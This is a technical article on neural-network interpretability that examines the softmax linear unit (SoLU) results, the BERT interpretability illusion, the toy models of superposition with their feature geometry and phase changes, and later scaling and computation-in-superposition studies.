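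If the two-tier reading is right, SoLU makes part of the layer easier to study and the rest harder. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the hidden features were essential to the model's performance and arguably less accessible than they would be in an ordinary transformer. In an ordinary model, a researcher can see that a polysemantic neuron has no single clear meaning, but in a SoLU model, a researcher who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could find sensible labels for many neurons and wrongly conclude that she had accounted for everything in the layer.

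### Did the recovery come from superposition?

The team also found this failure encouraging, describing the recovery of performance as "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring the superposition hypothesis to its alternatives.

If networks rely on superposition, suppressing it should hurt their performance, and allowing it again should restore that performance. Performance did fall with SoLU alone and recovered with the LayerNorm. Text unrelated to a neuron's main meaning also appeared at low activations, where hidden features would be expected.

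But the same pattern could arise if SoLU's outputs were too small for the network to train well, which was the team's original reason for adding the LayerNorm. A translation experiment gives reason to take this explanation seriously. In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced the ReLU in a transformer's MLP layers with a plain softmax. They scored its German-to-English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. The model scored 34.22 with ReLU, 33.08 with softmax, and 34.21 with softmax and an added LayerNorm.

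Shen and colleagues blamed the small size of the layer's output. They compared its variance with that of the residual stream, to which the layer adds its result. The ratio was 0.27 with ReLU but only 0.01 with softmax, so the softmax layer's contribution was tiny compared with the residual stream. LayerNorm raised the ratio to 0.34.

They also found that the softmax gave more than 85 percent of the total weight to the top 0.2 percent of neurons. They argued that most of the others then received too little training signal to learn well. The concentration increased in wider layers, which might offer an explanation other than superposition for why SoLU alone had hurt Anthropic's larger models more.

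Shen and colleagues used softmax(x) rather than the softmax linear unit's x·softmax(x), placed the LayerNorm after the layer's second matrix rather than before it, and worked with a small translation task. Their result doesn't exclude superposition, since a LayerNorm in that position would also enlarge a faint pattern spread over many neurons. But it shows that this kind of loss and recovery of performance is, on its own, weak evidence for superposition.

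Another possibility is that an extra LayerNorm helps any transformer, with or without SoLU. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) tested one in the position Anthropic later used, but in models with GeLU. In a model with 125 million parameters, perplexity was 15.88 with this LayerNorm and 16.14 without it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so the difference in loss is about 0.016.

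The general benefit of an extra LayerNorm probably explains only a fraction of the performance that SoLU models recovered with one. In Elhage and colleagues' comparisons, a 5 percent change in effective model size corresponded to a change in loss of roughly 0.01. Without the LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like models 30 to 50 percent smaller, which at that rate would raise the loss by about 0.07 to 0.14. The models and data were different, so this comparison is rough. It also gives little evidence about how much LayerNorm helps after a function whose outputs are as small as SoLU's.

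Anthropic also trained a control model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Its loss would have helped to separate the explanations, but the paper reports only how raters judged its neurons. Their judgments are slightly puzzling, because the LayerNorm alone seemed to make neurons easier to read. Perhaps the mild competition it introduces encourages some features to line up with neurons, while its rescaling still lets the others through.

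A better experiment would multiply SoLU's output by a fixed number, the same for every input, to bring typical activations up to a normal size. A spread feature would remain just as weak relative to a concentrated one. If performance still recovered, superposition would have had little to do with it, and if it didn't, the case for superposition would be much stronger. Elhage and colleagues rated their results "moderate evidence" for the hypothesis, which seems slightly generous because the size of the outputs accounts so well for the translation results.

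### Judging neurons by their strongest activations

After publication, the team added a note to the paper saying it had lost confidence in the blinded study's measure because it covered only each neuron's strongest firings. Those examples show whether a neuron has a single meaning when it is very active, but not whether it does at lower activations.

The team had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once researchers try to make the strongest activations monosemantic. SoLU, for example, can push unrelated features into the weak activations, which the raters never judged, so the score could improve without the layer representing fewer features in superposition. The team concluded that the score is probably a poor guide for research into monosemantic architectures, though a neuron's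 strongest examples may still identify a feature that it represents more strongly than others.

The alternative is to examine the whole range of activations. The curve-detector researchers had done this for one neuron in 2020. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic team's next major attempt at the problem, also used examples from every level of activation.

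Researchers at Google had already found a different way the strongest examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed sentences from four collections of text to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For a given unit, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

Among questions from Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with dates. The top sentences from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the unit.

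Many other units behaved similarly. The annotators examined 25 random units and found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four collections. Two annotators independently found some pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14 percent of random sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and attributed it partly to the narrowness of each collection. The collections occupied such separate regions of BERT's activation space that a simple linear classifier could usually identify which one a sentence came from. The researchers also attributed the illusion to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together and the annotators' readiness to see patterns that weren't there.

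The "neurons" in the BERT study were coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer. Random directions in the same space showed patterns just as often, in 82 percent of cases, so the coordinates did not seem special. We therefore can't infer from the study how many of SoLU's neurons were misleading.

The illusion in BERT arises because a narrow collection of text leaves out other kinds of text that would activate the unit strongly. In SoLU models, raters instead miss the examples that activate a neuron weakly, and a broader collection would not help if they still looked only at the strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues cited the BERT study as a warning and said they were not highly confident in most of their interpretations of individual neurons.

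### Was SoLU an improvement?

In 2022 the team called SoLU a "double-edged sword" but considered it a net gain because they understood many more features than before. The hidden features were a significant concern, but they would not have been easy to understand in an ordinary transformer either.

This is a reasonable defence of SoLU as a research tool, since researchers can learn a lot from a method that reveals only some features, provided they remember that it doesn't show the others. It is less convincing as a defence of the broader claim that changing the architecture can make a model much more readable without any drawback. Part of the apparent improvement came from looking at activations before the LayerNorm, where the features that would make neurons harder to interpret are weakest. Elhage and colleagues also couldn't rule out that other choices in their models, such as the type of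 attention or the mix of training text, were necessary for the benefit.

Later descriptions of SoLU have not always acknowledged these limits. *Neuron to Graph* took SoLU models to have more neurons that represent a single feature, but a study of the strongest firings could not establish that. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), by contrast, described polysemanticity as pushed into other neurons and the LayerNorm rather than eliminated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly describes secondary neurons that remain polysemantic at low activations, which the LayerNorm then amplifies.

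A single neuron could have one clear meaning at high activations and several others at low ones. The "left" and "right" neuron, one of the apparent successes, also responded to unrelated text when weakly active. So the network had not simply divided its neurons into those with one meaning and those with several.

SoLU therefore did not produce monosemantic neurons, although it made many neurons easier to read. The network could get around the constraint through the LayerNorm, so a stricter design that prevented this might still work. The team then tried much stronger forms of activation sparsity, but by October 2023 Bricken and colleagues had concluded that these could not prevent polysemanticity either, for a reason that does not depend on LayerNorm.

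## The toy models of September 2022: more features than dimensions

The SoLU results fitted the superposition hypothesis but had other possible explanations, and the Anthropic team knew of no clear demonstration that neural networks use superposition. The team published one on 14 September 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance and could read from the weights how the network represented it.

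### The experiment

The researchers wanted to know whether a network can compress a long list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. Nobody knows the true features of language or images, so they generated artificial ones. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most experiments the features are independent and have the same S. If S is 0.99, each feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, which is a density of 0.01.

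Each feature also has an importance I_i, which determines how much an error on that feature counts. In a real network that tells dog breeds apart, for example, a feature for floppy ears would matter more than most.

The network compresses x into a vector h with m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct x:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i, adds a learned number b_i (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

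$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

As a control, the team trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

The ReLU acts only on the output, so the hidden vector h has no privileged basis. This version of the experiment can therefore test whether a network can store features in superposition, but not what happens to neurons.

The first runs used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The researchers measured the length of each feature's direction, W_i, which is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it does not. They also measured how much each direction overlapped with the others.

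The linear model represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and ignored the other fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present, but began to represent more than five as the features became sparser. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, while the most important ones still had a dimension each. At first, features shared dimensions in antipodal pairs, pointing in exactly opposite directions. At the highest sparsity, all the features were in superposition. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.9 times as important as the one before, showed essentially the same pattern.

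One toy model had five features to represent in two dimensions. When all five were always present, it kept only the two most important. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

The toy models provide much stronger evidence that superposition can occur than the SoLU results do, because their features are known and anyone can inspect the weight matrix W. They don't show whether large networks face similar conditions.

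### Why the ReLU matters

Why does such a small change to the network make superposition worthwhile? For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted earlier mathematical work on linear networks and found that training in effect minimises

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum, which the team called feature benefit, is smaller when the network represents more features. The second sum is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap.

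A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why the linear model gains nothing by sharing. Let the weights be a and −b. The expression then simplifies to

$$1 + (1 - a^2 - b^2)^2$$

This is never less than 1, and the network already reaches 1 by representing one feature fully and ignoring the other. Sharing can match that but not improve on it, however sparse the features are.

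With the ReLU, the result depends on how many features are active at once. If features are very sparse, most inputs contain no active feature or only one. When feature i alone is active, at full strength, the error is

$$I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

Suppose W_j and W_i point in roughly opposite directions, so their dot product is negative. The output for the absent feature j would be negative, but the ReLU replaces it with zero, the correct value. Negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is active. In the linear model, it would cause as much error as positive interference of the same size.

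A negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference, which the ReLU alone does not. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector has a dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and the bias can remove the positive ones. But the bias also reduces the output for the feature that is present, so the network makes its vectors slightly longer to compensate. By a simple calculation, a bias of about −0.45 lets the network reproduce a lone feature exactly at full strength, while one at half strength comes out as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

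The main drawback of superposition appears when several features occur together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the ReLU model recovers it exactly at any strength. But if all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart.

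### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case, two features in one dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper. Let both features have density p, and let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I, where I is at most 1.

The network could give the whole dimension to the first feature. The best it can then do for the second is to output its average value, p/2, every time. The average square of the feature is p/3, so the cost is its variance multiplied by its importance:

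$$\text{cost of dropping the second feature} = I\left(\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

Alternatively, the network could store both features with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are exactly right unless both features are present, which happens with probability p². In that case, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers is 1/6, so

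$$\text{cost of storing both} = (1+I)\,\frac{p^2}{6}$$

When features are very rare, storing both gives a much lower loss than dropping one, because the loss from storing both depends on p² rather than p. If the features are equally important and p is 0.1, the loss is 0.031 from dropping one and 0.003 from storing both. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.098 from dropping one and 0.27 from storing both. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7.

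For other values of I, the crossover is at

$$p = \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

A second feature that is a tenth as important as the first is worth storing alongside it only if the second feature's density is below 16 percent. At higher densities, the damage to the first feature outweighs the gain from storing the second.

Elhage and colleagues tested the same case by training ten models at each point on a grid, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and the team called this a phase change. Comparing the theoretical losses of the three arrangements gave a similar map. As the features become rarer, the lowest achievable loss changes continuously, with a kink where the loss curves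 of two arrangements cross. The best arrangement switches suddenly at that point. Tests with three features in two dimensions also showed abrupt switches.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without biases. His solution, which Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, shows that the three fixed arrangements are a simplification. The best weights often resemble one of them without matching it, and in some places they change smoothly from one arrangement to another. These smooth changes explain a blurry patch in the map of trained models.

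McGrath also found an arrangement the team hadn't considered. When both features are common and important, the best weights are about 1/√2 for each, so the network can't distinguish the features and outputs their average for both. For equally important features, this gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. But a model without biases can't output the mean of a dropped feature. It has to output zero, which raises the loss to p/3. The new arrangement therefore seems to result at least partly from leaving out the bias.

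The exact boundary also depends on the data. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing both features gives an expected loss of 2p², and dropping one gives p if the network outputs zero for it, so superposition has the lower loss when p is below 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. In all these versions, superposition has the lower loss when features are rare enough.

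Shi and colleagues' version also shows that recovering the features depends heavily on how they are read. As the binary features become rarer, the ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in each, but the best linear decoder never recovers more than half. Researchers often train a linear classifier, or probe, on a network's activations to test whether a feature is present, but a poor score doesn't prove that the feature is absent.

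### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study larger cases, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of represented features by summing the squared lengths of the W_i, then divided 30 by that total to get the dimensions per represented feature.

As the features became sparser, this number stayed near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, though they had expected it to fall steadily. At 1/2 the network stored features in antipodal pairs, so 30 dimensions held about 60 features, and the network did not represent the remaining 340.

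An average can hide differences between features, so the team also defined the dimensionality of a single feature:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features, including this one, lie along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an antipodal pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the dot products with the other two features are −1/2, so each feature scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

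When the team plotted this number for every feature, the points clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponded to a geometric shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is like a cube whose top face has been twisted by 45 degrees. It appears here because the network is solving something close to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons would arrange themselves on a sphere. Interference between features has the same role as the repulsion between electrons. For eight points, the antiprism is a better solution than the cube.

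The network divided the 30-dimensional space into small perpendicular subspaces and put one two- or three-dimensional shape in each. Features in different subspaces don't interfere with each other, so only a few others can disturb each feature. This probably helps because errors become much worse when many features interfere at once.

The dimensionalities usually added up to about m. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained why in a comment that Elhage and colleagues added to the paper. When the vectors are evenly spread out, D_i roughly equals the leverage score, a quantity from linear algebra, and leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions the vectors span. The features therefore share a limited total dimensionality. Shi and colleagues point out that dimensionality is identical to what later researchers called feature capacity.

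The regular shapes depend partly on all the features being alike. The team started with five features in two dimensions, each feature having a density of 5 percent, and then varied the density of one. As that feature became rarer, the pentagon bent and the other features moved into the rare feature's space. When it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the team fit each model several times and kept the best.

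The geometry also affected how the networks learned. In one run that ended with all the features in antipodal pairs, individual features jumped between dimensionalities, and the loss dropped each time. The researchers wondered whether the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small drops like these.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes the geometry as almost "too elegant to be true" and perhaps at least partly peculiar to its model. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah later found that cleaner shapes tended to appear when more features competed for space or when training lasted longer, so the shapes aren't automatic even within the toy model.

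### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Fur and ears tend to appear in the same photographs, and most text is in only one language at a time. Elhage and colleagues imitated both patterns, using sets of features that were always present or absent together and other sets in which only one feature could be active at a time.

The networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions, which kept them from interfering. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference. When there was no room to make correlated features perpendicular, the networks placed them side by side. When space was even tighter, the networks merged them into one direction that represented their sum and discarded their difference. In a test with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when the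 density was below about 5 percent, and all three had merged by about 25 percent.

A larger test used two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions. The features within each set had nearly perpendicular directions, and the overlaps were between the two sets. If real networks do this, a researcher who looked only at a narrow kind of text might see almost no superposition, even though the model as a whole had a lot of it.

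*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that correlated features matter more than this brief investigation implied. The researchers trained toy models on lists of the words in passages of internet text. The models arranged words according to how often they appeared together, so that the words in a passage reinforced one another. Interference then helped the models recover the active words, and the ReLU still prevented them from reporting absent ones. The researchers concluded that the usual account, in which interference is noise and features form regular shapes to minimise it, is incomplete for realistic data.

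Elhage and colleagues saw a hint of this when their networks placed correlated features side by side, but treated it as a second-best arrangement. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a related distinction between incidental interference, where unrelated features share space, and structural interference, where overlaps reflect how concepts are related. If structural interference is common, splitting activations into separate features could discard information the network uses.

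### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition might make networks more vulnerable to such inputs. The output for a feature depends only on that feature when there is no superposition, but superposition makes it also depend a little on every feature whose direction overlaps with it. An attacker can then shift the output by making small changes to all of those features at once.

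The team tested attacks up to a tenth of the size of a typical input. They first searched for attacks with gradient descent, but this worked badly on very sparse data because the ReLUs were usually off and gave no gradient. So they calculated the most damaging attack on each feature directly from the weights. As superposition appeared, vulnerability rose to more than three times the level of a model without superposition, closely following the number of features per dimension.

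A short calculation suggests why the two curves match so well. Suppose W_i has length 1 and the output for feature i is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The best attack of size λ on that output produces a squared error of λ²/D_i. In an antipodal pair, where D_i is 1/2, this is twice the error that an attack of the same size would cause if the feature had its own dimension, and in a pentagon it's 2.5 times. In this model, the link between superposition and vulnerability follows almost directly from the definition of dimensionality.

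That makes the result solid for the toy model, but it gives little evidence about how much of real networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues noted that adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition, and were reluctant to say how much it contributes in practice.

They also tried the reverse, training networks to resist attacks in the hope that this would remove superposition. The training reduced superposition, but to eliminate it completely, they had to use attacks 80 percent as large as the input, which they considered unreasonable.

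### How many features fit?

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into m dimensions grows exponentially with m, but a network can't necessarily store that many features, because it also has to recover them.

If n features each have density p, about pn of them are active on a typical input. With random directions in m dimensions, the interference is about √(pn/m). If the density stays the same and this error must stay below a fixed level, n can grow only in proportion to m, so doubling the number of dimensions roughly doubles the number of usable features.

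Elhage and colleagues made a similar argument more rigorously with a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. To recover every vector of length n with at most k nonzero entries, the number of measurements must be at least some constant times k log(n/k). In the toy model the measurements are the m hidden dimensions and k is roughly pn. Substituting this gives an upper limit of the form

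$$n \le C\,\frac{m}{p\,\log(1/p)}$$

where C is a constant that the argument doesn't specify. The limit is linear in m, but it rises quickly as features become rarer. When the density falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, it grows about fivefold, and it grows almost sevenfold again when the density falls to 0.1 percent.

The proof assumes that the network recovers every sparse input with a small error and that W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Trained toy models often meet neither assumption, because they ignore some features completely to represent others well.

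The limit also depends on how the network reads the features. Shi and colleagues report that sparse optimisation, an elaborate search for the sparsest explanation of h, needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A single linear map that must work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of that number. The toy model reads features with only one linear map followed by a ReLU, so it may fall well short of the compressed-sensing limit.

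The team considered linear growth good news for eliminating superposition, since a wider network would need to make room for only a manageable number of features. However, this assumes the density stays fixed. The features a larger language model adds, such as facts about increasingly obscure people, are probably rarer than those a smaller model already has. In the extreme case where the number of active features stays constant as n grows, the compressed-sensing bound allows n to grow exponentially with m. The bound therefore doesn't determine how wide a language model would have to be to do without superposition.

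### Replications and later tests

The basic findings are easy to reproduce. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, Tom McGrath at DeepMind, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI replicated parts of the work with their own code, using an early description of the experiments. Elhage and colleagues published these researchers' comments with the paper and later added replications by Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn. Together, the replications covered the basic experiments, the phase change and much of the geometry.

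The replications make it very unlikely that a bug or a lucky choice of settings produced the results, but they can't show whether real networks behave the same way. Sachan also found that the map of phases looked quite different with other activation functions. This gave some support to the idea behind SoLU that changing the activation function could affect how much superposition a network uses.

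Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models, and perhaps its connection with adversarial examples to hold there too. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the sudden jumps during training. They had chosen the sparsity and importance of every feature in the toy models, and nobody knew the corresponding values for a language model.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared the toy model with real language models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. They trained a slightly modified toy model in which some features were much more common than others, and controlled superposition through weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks the weights at each step. Strong weight decay kept superposition weak, while a negative setting made it strong by pushing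 each feature's vector towards length 1.

With weak superposition, the toy model represented the most common features and ignored the rest. Its loss came almost entirely from the ignored features, so how fast the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the model represented all the features, and its loss came from their overlaps. In a model of width m, the average squared overlap of nearly perpendicular vectors is about 1/m. The loss fell at about the same rate for a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width roughly halved it.

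Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured how much tokens overlapped in the matrix that converts the final residual vector into token scores. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1.

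The overlaps on their own are weak evidence. These models fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors must overlap, and even random vectors would have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The agreement in the loss is more interesting because it isn't guaranteed. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth also affects the loss in a way they can't yet predict, and they cite another toy model that gives the same 1/m rule under different assumptions. Their measurements also cover the tokens at the very end of the network, not the features in its MLP layers.

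In the original account, the data largely determined whether superposition occurred. Liu and colleagues found that they could also increase or reduce it on the same data by changing only how the model was trained. This suggests that a network without superposition is achievable, but among toy models of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues proposed encouraging superposition so that smaller models could match larger ones, which is the opposite of what Anthropic had hoped to do in 2022.

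## What the toy models showed about neurons, and three proposed remedies

The first toy model showed that a network can store features in superposition. But its hidden layer has no neurons, so it can't show why some neurons respond to one feature and others to several. Elhage and colleagues studied this by adding an activation function to the hidden layer and then giving the network something to compute.

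### Giving the toy model neurons

In the first model, the output depends on W only through the product WᵀW. For any rotation matrix O, (OW)ᵀ(OW) equals WᵀW, so rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output, and the hidden layer's coordinates have no special meaning.

Elhage and colleagues changed this by applying a ReLU to the hidden layer as well:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

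The new ReLU gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, so its coordinates count as neurons and we can interpret the matrix W directly. Each row corresponds to a neuron and each column to a feature, so a neuron is monosemantic if its row has one large entry and polysemantic if it has several.

The main runs used ten features and five neurons, and each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small networks were hard to train well, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and showed the one with the lowest loss.

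| Density (1−S) | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 and above | 5 | none |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, sharing three features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, sharing five features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, sharing six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 5, sharing eight features |
| 0.04 and below | none | 5, with a pair of neurons for each feature |

As features became rarer, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic, and at intermediate levels of rarity the same network had both kinds. The most important features kept their own neurons longest. The changes looked abrupt, much like the phase change for single features, though the team wasn't sure how to define a phase change for neurons.

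Where features shared neurons, the networks encoded them in surprisingly regular patterns. When three features share two neurons, for example, they can have input weights of roughly (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). After the ReLU, the first feature activates only the first neuron, the second only the second, and the third both. A negative bias on the third output can then distinguish both neurons being active from only one, at least when a feature is at full strength. In the sparsest runs, each feature had a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, enough for all ten features.

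The team kept the best of 1,000 networks, so these results show the best arrangement found at each density. A single training run may miss it, but typical solutions were often similar.

Elhage and colleagues' more serious objection to their own model was that its task is to copy the input, and a hidden ReLU doesn't help with copying. When they gave the hidden layer a bias, training made all the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Without a bias but with many features, the network imitated a bias by averaging over the features. An MLP layer needs its activation function, so a network that uses one only when it has no alternative is a poor stand-in.

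### Absolute values with too few neurons

The team therefore chose a task that is impossible without the hidden ReLU. Each feature, when present, now takes a value between −1 and 1, and the network has to output its absolute value. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first neuron handles positive values and the second handles negative ones. The network now has separate input and output weights:

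$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1x), \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_2h + b)$$

With three features and six neurons, the trained network used two neurons per feature, the obvious solution. The researchers then gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, and made each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before.

Without superposition, 40 neurons can handle 20 features. One would expect this with dense data, since the other 80 features together carry only about 1 percent of the total importance. Every neuron was monosemantic when all features were always present, and still was at a density of 0.3. At 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.03, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. At 0.001, all 40 were highly polysemantic.

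Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can both store features and compute in superposition. They suggested that real networks might be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which each feature would have its own neurons.

They worked out part of the method in a network with only a little superposition. Most of its neurons computed absolute values in the ordinary way, but in each of two pairs, one neuron served two features, a and b, with very unequal weights. In the team's example, the input weights are 2 for a and −1/2 for b, and the output weights have the reciprocal magnitudes, 1/2 for a and 2 for b. The neuron's activation is ReLU(2a − b/2), so it responds to positive values of a and negative values of b.

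| Input | Neuron's activation | Added to output for a | Added to output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

If the weights were equal in size, each feature would add an error of 1 to the other's output. The unequal weights shrink one of these errors to 0.25 and raise the other to 4. A second neuron removes the larger error by firing when a is positive and lowering the output for b by at least 4. The total is then zero or negative, so the final ReLU outputs zero. The remaining error of 0.25 adds only a sixteenth as much to the loss as an error of 1 would, because the loss squares each error.

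The team called this pattern asymmetric superposition with inhibition. It explains most of what the unusual neurons did, but not a few small weights that seemed to act as biases. The pattern relies on sparsity, because strong inhibition can erase b when both features are present. On its own, it saves no neurons, since two ordinary neurons could compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(−b) without error. It can be worthwhile only if the inhibiting neuron also has another use.

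### One strong feature and several weak ones

At intermediate densities, many neurons in the 40-neuron network had one large input weight and several smaller ones. Elhage and colleagues called the feature with the large weight "primary" and the others "secondary". Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features.

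A neuron could have an input weight of 1 for its primary feature and 0.2 for each of ten secondary features. If all eleven features are equally common, take values between 0 and 1, and almost never occur together, almost every activation above 0.2 comes from the primary feature. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would call the neuron monosemantic, even though about ten out of eleven activations come from the secondary features.

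The SoLU study had found this pattern in a language model, where the neuron for "left" and "right" also responded weakly to unrelated text. The toy network reproduces the pattern without SoLU or LayerNorm. The problem with judging neurons by their strongest activations may therefore be quite general, though the team considered the resemblance only suggestive.

Weak activations can substantially affect the output, as the asymmetric neuron shows. Feature a can activate it up to 2, while feature b never activates it above 0.5. Because b has the larger output weight, that weak activation still produces the full correct value for b.

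Elhage and colleagues pointed to two other observations that fit their model. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, and later layers detect more complex things, which are presumably rarer. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are extremely polysemantic. If that layer distinguishes uses of the same token, such as "die" in German and in English, it needs a great many rare features. The team knew about both patterns before building the toy models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

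### Do small networks really compute in superposition?

Storing many features is a different problem from computing them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that such computation involves more interference than storage does, because the features also interact through the activation function.

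Hänni, Mendel and colleagues wrote in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that Anthropic's 2022 toy models "involve almost no computation". An absolute value depends on only one input, whereas most interesting computations combine several.

Hänni and colleagues studied a task that does combine inputs. Given m features, each 0 or 1, a layer must determine for every pair whether both are present. The simple solution uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so 100 features require 4,950 neurons.

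Their alternative connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features 1 and 2 shows whether both are present. If few features are active at once, other inputs rarely disturb these neurons, and the average is close to the right answer. The number of neurons required increases far more slowly with m than the number of pairs does. The method works even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

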